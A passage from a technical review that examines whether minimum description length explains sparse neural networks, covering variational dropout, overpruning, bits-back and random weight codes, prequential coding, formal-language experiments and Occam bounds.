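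That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The experiment's version of variational dropout did worse than the original, which reached an error of 1.92 percent with about 1.5 percent of the weights. The log-sum runs also used a different penalty from the one derived for variational dropout. With 60,000 examples, the derived penalty starts to flatten at weights of around 1/√60,000, or 0.004. The log-sum runs used ε = 2, so their penalty is nearly proportional to |w| for weights far below 2, as in the Lasso. They also used a multiplier of 0.001 instead of 1/60,000, to allow for the weaker effect of dropout noise in classification. The experiment shows that this degree of sparsity requires neither noise nor a variational posterior, but it does not confirm the exact equivalence in a deep network.

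The results also limit how much of the sparsity any objective can explain. The three variational runs share an objective, apart from the difference at μ = 0, yet they kept between 2.4 and 59.5 percent of the weights. Their learning rates differed, and LeJeune and colleagues found that the slowest run became sparser with more training. Still, the path of training matters as much for the penalty explanation as it did for the coding one.

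### Units that independent noise switches off

A variational posterior with independent noise on each weight can also produce zeros for a reason unrelated to the log-uniform prior. Trippe and Turner (2018) showed this with a Gaussian prior in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained a network with one layer of 50 hidden units to predict Boston house prices from 13 inputs. After training, 39 of the units had an output weight whose posterior was concentrated near zero, and the posteriors of all their incoming weights had returned to the prior. During training, the fit to the training data first improved and then got worse, which is a sign of underfitting.

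The KL divergence explains this. Under a standard Gaussian prior, an incoming weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 2.6 bits, so 13 of them take about 34. Giving the unit's single output weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 takes only 5.9 bits. The incoming weights then have no effect on the predictions and can return to the prior, where they take no bits. Switching the unit off shortens the code for the weights by at least 28 bits, so training will switch it off unless the unit shortens the code for the labels by more than that.

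Trippe and Turner tested whether training switched off units only because the network had more than it needed. They drew all the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, used it to generate 5, 25 or 100 data points, and started training from the true weights with very little noise. Training still switched off many units, though fewer when there were more data. With so few data points, the true posterior should be very uncertain about most output weights, rather than confident that they are zero.

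The prior here is proper, so the variational code length is a valid code length, and switching off units shortens it. A defender of MDL could therefore attribute the sparsity to description length. But the variational code length exceeds −log2 Z by the KL divergence between q and the true posterior. The zeros reduce this excess by making the true posterior easier to approximate with independent noise. A code that used the true posterior would be shorter and would not need the zeros.

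Other work finds the same effect. *Structural learning and local minima* reports that posteriors with independent factors often cause automatic pruning when the data cannot determine every parameter. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves that, as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, the KL term pulls each output weight towards zero, and that the result differs considerably from the true posterior. *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports a similar problem in networks that encode each image as a set of random variables. On MNIST, only 30 of 50 variables remained active. The pruning occurred even in models that underfitted the data, and inactive variables almost never became active again.

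The loss in accuracy is less clear. Trippe and Turner compared learned noise with noise fixed at one level, which cannot switch units off in this way. Fixed noise gave better predictions on four of six small datasets, but the advantage was much larger than the standard errors on only one, about the resistance of yacht hulls. A posterior with correlated noise within each layer should be closer to the true posterior, but it did worst on all six datasets, so allowing correlations is not a proven solution. Trippe and Turner suggest that training may have been noisier for this posterior because they could not use the same method to reduce gradient noise.

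Trippe and Turner suggest that over-pruning may also explain why variational dropout produces sparse networks and why Blundell and colleagues could remove 98 percent of a network's weights, but they did not test either method. The suggestion fits the larger networks that lost accuracy when variational dropout pruned them too early. It fits LeNet-5 less well, because that network's error fell slightly when variational dropout removed more than 99 percent of its weights.

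The effect also matters for pruning rules that measure description length directly. *Principled Pruning of Bayesian Neural Networks Through Variational Free Energy Minimization* (Beckers, van Erp and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayesian model reduction, as Marković and colleagues did. Variational free energy is another name for the variational code length in nats. If q has independent noise, a low free energy may partly reflect how easy the smaller model is to approximate.

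### Pruning by size, and the reasons for doing it

LeJeune and colleagues show that magnitude pruning also corresponds to a penalty, which is zero if at most k weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise. This is exactly the right penalty if the aim is to fit the data as well as possible with at most k nonzero weights. They therefore find it unsurprising that magnitude pruning matched more complicated methods in Gale and colleagues' large 2019 comparison.

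That comparison included a third method, ℓ0 regularisation, which multiplies each weight by a random gate and penalises the expected number of open gates. On the translation task, ℓ0 regularisation and variational dropout gave the best results at low and moderate sparsity. On ResNet-50, hundreds of runs with ℓ0 regularisation produced either networks with no zeros or networks that did little better than guessing. Well-tuned magnitude pruning removed 80 percent of the weights and reduced accuracy by 0.17 percentage points.

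Gale and colleagues also trained networks from scratch using the pattern of nonzero weights that magnitude pruning had found. These networks did worse than those pruned during training, even with twice as many training steps, and the gap widened as sparsity increased. A sparse network can therefore have a short description and still be hard to find without first training a dense one.

More recent work justifies sparse weights by their practical benefits. In 2025, Gao and colleagues used a form of magnitude pruning to make transformers interpretable, and others prune language models to save memory and computation. Neither aim requires a sparse network to predict better than a dense one. Researchers can decide how sparse to make a network by weighing these benefits against the lost accuracy, without asking whether it has the shortest description.

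### Which penalties define a code

A defender of MDL can reply that a penalty can itself define a code. If a penalty R(w) is measured in nats over the whole training set and the total mass of e^(−R(w)) is finite, dividing e^(−R(w)) by that mass gives a proper prior, which gives a code on a fine grid. The division adds the same constant to every code length, so the weights that minimise the penalised loss also minimise a two-part description length.

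Only some sparsity penalties pass this test. In the table, the minimax concave penalty rises like the Lasso near zero and then becomes flat. LeJeune and colleagues found that the penalty behind ℓ0 regularisation resembles the minimax concave penalty.

| Penalty | Total mass of e^(−R) | Can give exact zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, c w² | Finite | No |
| Lasso, c \|w\| | Finite | Yes |
| Log-sum, c ln(\|w\| + ε), with c above 1 | Finite | Yes |
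| Log-sum with c at or below 1 | Infinite | Yes |
| Variational dropout, after choosing the best noise | Infinite | Yes |
| Minimax concave penalty | Infinite | Yes |
| At most k nonzero weights, of any size | Infinite | Yes |

A penalty corresponds to a code only if the prior it implies has finite mass, which depends on how fast the penalty grows for large weights, while exact zeros depend on its slope at zero. A log-sum penalty with c = 1.01 has a code and one with c = 0.99 does not, but the two would remove almost the same weights. Weight decay has a code but removes no weights. Having a code therefore doesn't explain why a penalty produces zeros.

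Variational dropout's penalty narrowly fails to define a normalizable prior. For large weights, the penalty R grows like ln|w|, so e^(−R) falls like 1/|w| and the tail has infinite mass. The mass near zero is finite, unlike the log-uniform prior's, because choosing the best noise stops the penalty from falling to minus infinity there. Multiplying the KL term by any number above 1 would make the tail's mass finite too, but the multipliers of one third and 0.05 make the tail heavier.

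The log-sum runs on LeNet-300-100 pass the test. The multiplier of 0.001, counted over their 48,000 training images, gives c = 48, and the corresponding prior is proper. On a grid with spacing 1/256, encoding a zero weight under this prior takes 4.4 bits, and any other value takes more. The 266,200 weights would therefore take almost 1.2 million bits, while all the MNIST labels can be encoded without a network in 199,000. The penalty produced a very sparse network, but under the corresponding code that network isn't a short description of the data.

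MDL can also explain the Lasso's zeros, but only if the sender picks a single setting of the weights, as in a two-part code. The explanation does not work in the variational form that Hinton and van Camp introduced. *Sparse Linear Identifiable Multivariate Modeling* (2010) explains that the corresponding Laplace prior does not give exact zeros under full Bayesian averaging, where exact zeros require a prior with positive probability at zero.

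Even the limit of k nonzero weights defines a code if each weight has only finitely many possible values. With 8 bits per value, this is the position code from the worked example. Every network with exactly k nonzero weights then has the same code length, so the choice of which weights to keep depends only on the loss on the labels. Description length can affect only the choice of k, which the user sets in magnitude pruning.

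## Whether the counted bits can be sent and decoded

A penalty can correspond to a valid code even if nobody could send a message of that length. Supporters and critics of the coding argument first disagree about whether such a message can be sent, because description length can explain sparsity only if training minimises the length of a message that a receiver could decode. For noisy weights, the relevant length is the variational code length, and whether a message can achieve it depends on what the receiver gets besides the weights.

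### Why a stored network loses the recovered bits

In the bits-back scheme that Honkela and Valpola describe, the net length of a noisy weight is only its KL divergence, because the receiver decodes the training data and then recovers a second message. Someone who downloads a network to classify new images has neither the training labels nor a second message. In the earlier example, transmitting a noisy weight took 21.3 bits, and the receiver recovered 18.2 of them. If the file holds only the weights, all 21.3 bits count, and a finer grid makes the file longer.

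In *Minimal Random Code Learning*, Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018) criticise Bayesian Compression, the method of Louizos and colleagues, because the bits-back argument motivates its objective but the method then stores one fixed set of pruned and rounded weights. An ordinary code for the rounded values takes at least the number of weights times the entropy of the values, which is the KL divergence for a q without noise. The small files that Louizos and colleagues report therefore do not have the length that their training minimised.

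Bits-back coding can work inside a single file if the receiver can read the random choice from the weights. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) applies this to language models pruned with SliceGPT, whose weight matrices can be rotated without changing the output. The sender uses bits from the part of the file already written to choose a rotation, then stores the rotated matrix. The receiver works out the rotation from that matrix and converts the rotation back into the original bits. This made the files 3 to 5 percent smaller. However, the method recovers only the choice among equivalent networks, not the noise in q, so it does not make the variational code length achievable for a stored network.

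### Sending the number of a random draw

Havasi and colleagues propose another way to send noisy weights, which needs neither the labels nor a second message. It works as follows.

1. Sender and receiver agree on a prior p and on a pseudorandom number generator with a known seed. Both can then generate the same list of weight settings drawn from p.
2. The sender trains q and generates the first K settings on the list, where K is 2 to the power of KL(q‖p) in bits.
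3. For each setting w, the sender calculates q(w)/p(w), then divides by the sum of these ratios to get probabilities.
4. The sender picks one setting with these probabilities and transmits its position on the list, which takes log2 K = KL(q‖p) bits.
5. The receiver generates the setting at that position and uses it as the network's weights.

The chosen setting is approximately a draw from q. If the distributions q for all possible data sets average to p, no scheme can use fewer bits than the KL divergence on average.

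The approximation can be poor for a single weight. With a standard Gaussian prior and a q with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.6 bits, so the list has about six draws. About a third of the time, none lies within two standard deviations of q's mean. Adding three bits raises the number of draws to about 49 and lowers the chance of this failure to about one in 5,000. Havasi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires somewhat more than K draws, but found that K draws were enough in their experiments.

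The main difficulty is computation, since every extra bit doubles the number of draws. A message of 12,000 bits would need a list of 2^12,000 settings. Havasi and colleagues therefore split the weights into random blocks and allotted 20 bits to each block of LeNet-5, which required about a million draws per block. During training, they gave each block its own multiplier on the KL term, raising the multiplier when the block exceeded its allotted bits and lowering it otherwise. After encoding a block, they fixed its weights and continued training the others to compensate. They also made some weights share values, which typically improved compression by a factor of about 1.5. Training and encoding a VGG-16 network took about a day on one graphics processor.

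The table converts their file sizes to bits. Deep Compression is the earlier pipeline that prunes, rounds and then encodes the weights.

| Network | Method | File (bits) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | Uncompressed | 13,760,000 | 0.7 |
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | Deep Compression | 352,000 | 0.8 |
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | Bayesian Compression | 18,400 | 1.0 |
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | Random code, lowest error | 24,200 | 0.69 |
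| LeNet-5 on MNIST | Random code, smallest file | 12,200 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Uncompressed | 480,000,000 | 6.5 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Bayesian Compression | 4,200,000 | 9.2 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Random code, lowest error | 3,100,000 | 6.57 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Random code, smallest file | 1,080,000 | 10.0 |

The random code does not prune any weights, yet its files were smaller than those of the pruned networks at similar or lower error. So a network does not have to be sparse for a receiver to decode it from a short file. The smallest LeNet-5 file is far shorter than the MNIST labels, which take 199,000 bits, but the smallest VGG-16 file is more than six times as long as the CIFAR-10 labels.

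### A prior that the receiver can draw from

The scheme requires a prior from which a computer can draw weights. Drawing from the log-uniform prior is impossible because it would require picking one of infinitely many doublings with equal probability. The length of the list is also undefined because the KL divergence contains the undetermined constant C. Under the convention of Molchanov and colleagues, a removed weight takes zero bits, so the list would have only one entry, which the receiver would have to accept whatever its value.

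The prior can be sampled once it is truncated to the range of single-precision numbers. The 5.5 bits for a fully noisy weight then correspond to a list of about 45 samples.

A separate Gaussian prior fitted to each weight is proper, but the receiver cannot sample from a Gaussian whose width only the sender knows. Havasi and colleagues also fitted their prior during training, but they used one width per layer, and these widths take few bits to send.

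### Limits on random codes

*Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) reviews the methods developed from this idea, known as relative entropy coding. Some exact methods have an expected message length that exceeds the information sent by only a logarithmic term and a constant. Part of this excess is unavoidable in general, because the receiver has to know where the message ends. The long search is also unavoidable for any method that picks from a list of independent draws, because the average number of draws grows at least exponentially with the information sent.

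Faster methods exist for single numbers. For uniform noise, the sender adds a random shift that both sides know, rounds to a grid and transmits the result, and the receiver subtracts the shift. Varying the grid width at random extends this to Gaussian noise. However, splitting a message into many small parts adds overhead for each part. With the integer code that Flamich and Gündüz use for list positions, even the first position takes one bit. Sending LeNet-5's 430,500 weights separately with this code would take at least 430,500 bits, about 35 times the size of Havasi and colleagues' smallest file.

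Flamich and Gündüz describe an application that encodes which weights to keep, the information that variational dropout leaves out. Several computers jointly train a mask that selects weights from a fixed random network. Each computer sends a random sample from its own distribution over masks, using the server's distribution as the prior, which the server can sample from. Sending a mask directly takes about one bit per weight, and the random code reduced this up to 82-fold.

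### Sending the labels without the weights

A network can also be sent without encoding its weights, by using a prequential code, which transmits only labels. Blier and Ollivier measured the length of this code for image classifiers, using the following procedure.

1. Sender and receiver share the images, the network design, the training procedure and a random seed.
2. The sender transmits the first few labels with a uniform code, at log2 10 = 3.3 bits each for ten classes.
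3. Both train the same network on those labels.
4. The sender encodes the next block of labels with the probabilities that this network assigns to them.
5. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat step 4 until no labels are left.

On MNIST the first block had 8 labels, and the network was retrained after 16, 32, 64 labels and so on. Each network's probabilities for the next labels sum to one, so the whole code satisfies Kraft's inequality. The receiver can train the final network on the decoded labels, so no weights are sent and no prior over them is needed. The code is short if the network predicts well at every stage of training, including the early ones.

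Blier and Ollivier compared the prequential code with the variational code and three kinds of two-part code. One stores each weight in 32 bits, and another uses published compressed networks. The third trains the network only within a random subspace, so that a few hundred or thousand numbers determine all the weights. The reported lengths for the two-part codes are lower bounds because they leave out the bits needed to encode the labels.

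| Code | MNIST (bits) | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 (bits) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no network | 199,000 | 10 | 166,000 | 10 |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600,000 | 98.4 | over 428,000,000 | 92.9 |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400,000 | 98.4 | over 14,000,000 | 93.3 |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9,280 | 90 | over 92,800 | 70 |
| Variational | 24,100 | 95.5 | 89,000 | 61.6 |
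| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5 | 45,300 | 93.3 |
| Prequential with switching | 4,050 | 99.5 | 34,600 | 93.3 |

The variational figures come from their text and appendix. Their main table gives different figures, 22,200 bits and 98.2 percent accuracy for MNIST and 66.5 percent accuracy for CIFAR-10, but the differences do not change the comparison. They tested random draws from q rather than the means, which partly explains the low accuracy on MNIST.

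Switching, the method in the last row, reduces a weakness of the prequential code. A large network predicts badly when it has seen only a few labels, and the bits this wastes stay in the total. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used earlier. Switching lets the sender use the best of several networks for each block, which saves about 11,000 bits.

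### What the measurements imply for weight codes

The variational code was about six times as long as the prequential one on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10, even though variational training minimises its own code length directly. Blier and Ollivier used proper Gaussian priors, so an unnormalised prior does not explain the gap, and they got similar results with several prior widths. They suggest that training may not find the best q, that independent Gaussians may be too far from the true posterior, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be long.

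At least 20,000 of the 24,100 bits for MNIST are therefore unnecessary for sending these labels. If these extra bits come from a poor fit between q and the posterior, some of the zero weights may only improve that fit, as in Trippe and Turner's experiments.

The smallest LeNet-5 file of Havasi and colleagues suggests that a variational code can take fewer than 24,100 bits on MNIST. But that file alone is three times as long as the prequential code for the labels and the network together. The networks differ, so this comparison does not measure the inefficiency of weight codes exactly, but it shows how far they can be from the shortest description.

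### How much of a prequential code describes the network

The regret is the prequential length minus the final network's loss on the training labels. Blier and Ollivier interpret it as the information that the weights contain about the labels. It should not be treated as the length of the weights, because the message consists only of labels and no part of it can be sent separately as a file of weights.

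Yang and colleagues proved a result that partly supports this interpretation. Suppose the images stay fixed and the labels vary as they would in new data sets. Training then produces a distribution over weights, which can serve as a prior. If training is deterministic, the average regret is at least the average code length of the weights under this prior. If training is random, the average regret is at least the average KL divergence, which is the net code length under bits-back coding.

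The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as they would get from someone who knew only the network's weights and how the training procedure responds to different labels. This condition can fail when the network underfits or when its weights almost identify the labels. Yang and colleagues cannot check it directly for deep networks. Three of their 99 networks for CIFAR-100 had a negative regret, which cannot bound any code length, and all three severely underfitted. The prior is proper, but nobody can write it down for a real training procedure, so the theorem does not provide a decoder for the weights.

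*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) combines the prequential idea with random codes to encode the network alone. A prequential code for text has to reproduce every training document exactly, including its unpredictable details. Requential coding instead sends training data that is only statistically similar to the original. At each step, the network being encoded, called the student, generates a list of possible training batches. The sender picks one using a second network, the teacher, which has trained on real data. The sender transmits that batch's position on the list, and the student trains on the batch. The receiver starts with the same student and repeats the generation and training, using the transmitted positions in place of the teacher.

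Each step takes at most about

KL + 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.2 bits on average,

where KL is the divergence of the teacher's distribution over batches from the student's. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. For models with 100 million weights trained on two billion tokens of text or images, the code was shorter than 4 bits per weight, while the prequential code exceeded 32. At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter codes. This is strong evidence that counting nonzero weights can be a poor guide to description length.

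The code encodes the student, which only approximates a network trained in the ordinary way. Encoding is also far too slow in practice, because each batch may require searching about 2^KL candidates. Decoding takes roughly as long as ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues therefore skip the search and calculate the length from batches drawn directly from the teacher. They call the regret a heuristic because it has no decoder. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) shows that the regret approximates the requential length with a fixed teacher, and should usually overestimate the length with a better teacher.

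### Where sparse training departs from a code

Many sparse methods multiply the KL term by a number below one. Kharitonov and colleagues, for example, used 0.05. Multiplying by 0.05 gives the same optimum as including every training example 20 times, but the sender needs to transmit each label only once.

For the Gaussian prior fitted to each weight, training with the full KL term removes any weight that saves less than 0.72 bits on the labels. Multiplying the KL term by 0.05 lowers this threshold to 0.036 bits. A weight that saves 0.72 bits then survives, but its full KL divergence is 2.2 bits, so keeping it makes the total about 1.5 bits longer than removing it. The smaller factor therefore keeps weights that minimizing the true description length would remove.

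The sender can still encode the q that results from multiplying the KL term by a factor below one. Havasi and colleagues also use such factors, but the full KL divergence determines the length of their message, so it is a mistake to treat the reduced KL term as the number of bits sent.

Pruning weights by a threshold also departs from the code. With bits-back coding, the receiver could apply the sender's threshold. With the random code, the receiver gets only one dense draw of the weights and can't tell which to prune without their noise ratios. To transmit the sparse network, the sender must also encode which weights are zero.

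Files also usually store fixed means, whereas the objective measures the code length and average loss of noisy weights. For a weight with mean 0 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior is 2.6 bits. Encoding the mean under the same prior takes 2.9 bits, on a grid whose rounding errors have the same variance as the noise. The size of a file of fixed weights can therefore come close to the KL divergence for weights like this one, if the sender matches the grid to the noise. But replacing noisy weights with their means can also ruin the network's predictions, as happened when Neklyudov and colleagues trained layers whose information was all in the variances.

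### Testing a particular sparse network

Showing that a particular sparse network has a shorter description than a dense network with the same error requires a decoder, the full size of the sparse network's file, and the size of the best file for the dense network. The sparse network's file must include the positions and values of the nonzero weights and any fitted settings of the prior. If the claim is that the network compresses its training data, the total must also include the labels, encoded using the network's predictions.

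Published results for LeNet-5 allow a rough comparison. Variational dropout kept about one weight in 280, or 1,540 weights, with a test error of 0.75 percent. The position code from the worked example needs about 14,700 bits to identify them, so at 8 bits per value the file would take about 27,000 bits. The random code stored a dense LeNet-5 with a test error of 0.69 percent in 24,200 bits. The sparse file would be shorter only if about 6 bits per value were enough, which Molchanov and colleagues did not measure.

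Another test would make pruning part of the shared training procedure in a prequential code. The receiver would prune the same weights as the sender, so the message would not need to list their positions. Comparing the message's length with and without pruning would show whether pruning helps the network predict labels it has not yet seen.

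## Whether the shortest description is a sparse network that predicts well

Minimum description length justifies sparsity only if sparse networks shorten a message that the receiver can decode. For sparsity to improve prediction as well, short messages must go with low error on new data. Researchers can test both conditions on small artificial tasks, where they know the correct network and can write it out in full.

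### Searching for the shortest network

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. For example, the language a^n b^n contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's. Their recurrent networks read a string one symbol at a time, keep a memory, and predict the next symbol. A network has to count to predict where a string in a^n b^n ends.

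Their code lists each unit, its activation function and its outgoing connections. Each weight is written as a sign and a fraction, whose numerator and denominator each take 2k + 1 bits, where k is the number of binary digits. The weights 2/5 and 1/10 each take 13 bits including the sign, while 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes 57 even though it is smaller. A missing connection takes no bits, so the code favours networks with few connections.

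The code length jumps when a weight changes slightly, which rules out gradient descent. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 125,000 random networks. In each of 25,000 generations, it copies the networks with the shortest total description and randomly changes the copies' weights, units and connections.

With 500 training strings, the resulting networks predicted every predictable symbol correctly in a^n b^n and three other counting languages. Lan and colleagues also proved that networks they had found were correct for strings of any length. On a^n b^n the loss was 0.258 bits per symbol, the lowest possible. The best of 84 conventional set-ups, some of which used L1 (the Lasso penalty) or L2 (weight decay), had a loss of 0.510. With only 100 strings, however, the network found by the search was 68.6 percent accurate on a language with four equal blocks of letters,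 compared with 99.8 percent for the best conventional network.

### Comparing penalties from the correct network

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the objective from the difficulty of the search. They put a correct network into the starting population and ran the same genetic algorithm with different penalties. If the objective is right, the search should keep the correct network or replace it with one at least as good.

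The table gives the code length of the winning networks and the percentage by which their test loss exceeded the lowest possible loss. The bracket tasks require matching one or two kinds of brackets.

| Task | Correct network (bits) | MDL winner (bits) | L1 winner (bits) | MDL test excess (%) | L1 test excess (%) | L2 test excess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 139 | 139 | 460 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 |
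| a^n b^n c^n | 241 | 241 | 366 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | 753 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 1,629 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | 1,268 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 1,215 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 |

The L1 and L2 winners overfitted. With one kind of bracket, for example, the L1 winner's loss was 3.6 percent below the true distribution's on the training strings but 7.5 percent above it on the test set. The MDL winners stayed close to the optimum on both.

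But the shortest description did not always contain a correct network. In the task with two kinds of bracket, the search replaced a correct network with a slightly wrong one because the wrong one took 252 fewer bits to describe and needed only 9 more bits to encode the training strings. In the English task, the network with the shortest total description gave some correct next words a probability of zero, so its test loss was infinite until Abudy and colleagues replaced those zeros with tiny probabilities.

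The comparison may also be unfair to L1. In their gradient-descent runs, Abudy and colleagues used a coefficient of one for the L1 penalty. The correct network for one kind of bracket then has an L1 penalty of 7, compared with a code length of 113 bits, so L1 discourages extra weights much less. They list only one random seed. They also supplied the correct networks, so the experiment does not show that the search would find them. The 2021 study is better evidence that it would.

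### Few digits or few weights

Abudy and colleagues did not count zero weights, but they reported the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum was larger for the MDL winner than for the L1 winner in three of the six tasks, including a^n b^n c^n, where it was 12.3 versus 5.4. When the search could change weights but not remove units or connections, MDL still shortened the English network from 870 to 552 bits. Replacing a fraction that takes many bits to encode with either 1 or 0 can produce such a saving.

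Their gradient-descent runs show how strongly the number of digits in the weights affects their length under this code. Training that started from a correct network for a^n b^n lengthened the code for the weights from 274 bits to between 5,500 and 5,900, because it turned simple fractions into long decimals. The sum of the weights' absolute values stayed between 56 and 58, and the test loss rose by less than half a percent. Most of the extra digits hardly affect the predictions, so a coarser grid or a code for noisy weights would leave them out.

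Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, explain why the digits in a network's weights should add to its description length. A single small weight with enough digits can store a large amount of memorised data, which neither L1, L2 nor a count of nonzero weights would detect. They also built a correct LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, for a^n b^n by hand. It was right for every n up to 1,500, whereas the best LSTM trained on strings with n up to 21 first failed at n = 73.

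They then moved the hand-built network's weights in random directions. The original weights were at a minimum of the description length, but not of the loss with L1, L2 or no penalty. The result for description length is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly any random step away from weights such as 1 or 1/2 gives fractions with longer codes. A wrong network with equally simple weights could also be at a minimum for this reason.

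### Repetition without zeros

A code can also use patterns across weights. Suppose we want to send a 100 by 100 matrix of weights with 8 bits per value. We start each message with a two-bit label that identifies which of four formats follows, so all the messages together satisfy Kraft's inequality.

| Matrix | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|
| Dense, no pattern | 80,000 |
| 500 nonzero weights in scattered positions | 6,900 |
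| Dense, each row a copy of the one above shifted by one place | 800 |
| The same, with 500 scattered weights set to zero | 3,700 |

The dense matrix with shifted rows takes about an eighth as many bits as the sparse one, because the receiver needs only its first row. Setting 5 percent of the dense matrix's weights to zero makes its description more than four times as long, because the sender must list the positions of the zeros. The repeated filters of a convolutional layer have this kind of shifted-row pattern.

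Shaw and colleagues asked whether a description length for transformers could reward every such pattern. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(f) of the shortest program that computes a function f. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that translates one language into the other. No general procedure can compute K(f), but it is possible to compute K_R(f), a version that considers only programs that run within fixed limits R on time and memory.

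Their first theorem states that there is a family of two-part codes for transformers, one for each R, such that

shortest total with a transformer ≤ min over f of [K_R(f) + L(D|f)] + constant.

The constant does not depend on the data or on R. As the limits grow, the right side decreases towards the same expression with K(f), which no other two-part code can beat by more than a constant. Shaw and colleagues call such codes asymptotically optimal.

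The proof builds a transformer whose fixed weights work as an interpreter. The program is stored in learned vectors placed before the input, and the prior gives a program of z bits a code length of z bits plus a constant. A second theorem extends the result to noisy weights whose prior is a fitted mixture of Gaussians. Vectors beyond the end of the program then keep the prior distribution, so they add nothing to the code length. They are random noise that doesn't affect the output, so the network can have this short description without those weights being zero.

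The construction also uses the same weights in every layer. Without this repetition, the upper bound on the code length grows with the number of layers, however short the program is. A wider transformer can hold a longer program in its weight matrices, but the number of weights then grows with the square of the program's length. Those matrices are highly structured, but the standard compression method of writing a matrix as a product of two thinner ones cannot shrink them much. That method generally fails on the matrix with shifted rows too.

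The constant can exceed any saving on a finite data set, and the theorems concern only the shortest description, which training may not find. In the test by Shaw and colleagues on strings with an odd or even number of ones, training did not find the much shorter network set by hand. On longer strings, the network it did find beat an ordinarily trained one by only four percentage points.

### Directions that leave the predictions unchanged

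Singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings give the same predictions, offers another way to shorten a code without zeros. Urdshals and colleagues restrict the weights to a bounded region, so the probabilities behind their volume-based code can sum to one. If the examples are independent and some setting of the weights matches the true distribution, their code exceeds the ideal one by

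λ log2 n − (M − 1) log2 log2 n + a bounded remainder,

where λ is the learning coefficient and M, the multiplicity, is a whole number of at least one.

For example, suppose two weights between −1 and 1 affect the output only through their product. Specifying each weight to within 0.001 takes 19.9 bits. Specifying only that the product is within 0.001 of 0.25 takes 9.5 bits, because increasing one weight can make up for decreasing the other. A product within 0.001 of zero takes 7.0 bits, because only one of the weights has to be small. λ is 1/2 for both products, but M is 2 when the product is zero and 1 otherwise. This code therefore favours zeros, but most of the saving comes from the freedom to vary the weights together.

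Urdshals and colleagues also tested pruning. They removed randomly chosen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text, and retrained for 1,000 steps. The resulting loss curves were so irregular that the researchers did not compare them with λ. Their evidence is better for other kinds of compression. Besides the result for coarser grids, they found that checkpoints with a larger estimated λ mostly tolerated less noise when it was scaled to each weight, as in variational dropout. But λ and the number of grid values needed both rise during training, so the close fit between them may partly reflect that shared trend.

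### From a short code to a limit on error

A code length can also give an upper limit on a network's error on new data. This result, the Occam bound, is simplest for predictors that make no training errors. Yang and colleagues give the standard proof in their paper on recursive language models.

1. Before seeing the data, choose a code that gives each predictor f a length L(f) and satisfies Kraft's inequality.
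2. If a predictor's error rate is above ε, the probability that it gets n independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn).
3. For each f, set ε(f) = [L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / n. If the error rate of f is above ε(f), f fits all the examples with probability at most δ × 2^(−L(f)).
4. Add these probabilities over all predictors. By Kraft's inequality, the sum is at most δ.

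With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor that fits all n examples therefore has an error rate of at most ε(f). The bound holds for whichever of them training selects. With 60,000 training examples, the bound reaches 100 percent when the description is about 86,600 bits long, so a longer description gives no guarantee.

If the dense LeNet-5 that Havasi and colleagues stored in 12,200 bits made no mistakes on the training digits, its error rate would be guaranteed, with 95 percent confidence, to be at most 14.1 percent. Under the same assumption, the limit for the sparse LeNet-5 from variational dropout, which takes about 27,000 bits, would be 31.2 percent. Zeros lower this limit only if they shorten the code. The actual test errors were 0.96 and 0.75 percent respectively, so the limits are far above the real errors and rank the two networks in the wrong order.

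Step 4 fails for the log-uniform prior because the prior's Kraft sum is infinite, which leaves no useful bound on the probability of a misleading fit. Truncating the prior helps only if the code length includes the normalizing constant. For LeNet-300-100, this constant is almost 1.5 million bits. Leaving it out raises the bound in step 4 from δ to about δ × 2^1,500,000, while including it gives a bound on the error far above 100 percent.

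The code must also be fixed before seeing the data, because step 2 applies only to a predictor and a tolerance chosen without looking at the examples. The sender may fit a prior to the trained weights if the bits for the prior's settings are counted. A PAC-Bayes bound gives a similar guarantee for noisy weights. It limits the average error over random draws from q, using the KL divergence of q from the prior in place of L(f), and it also requires a proper prior that does not depend on the training labels.

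Shaw and colleagues write that Lotfi and colleagues (2022, 2024) tightened compression bounds by combining methods such as rounding, training in a small subspace and low-rank matrices, but that such methods have not yet led to an MDL-based penalty that reliably improves generalisation.

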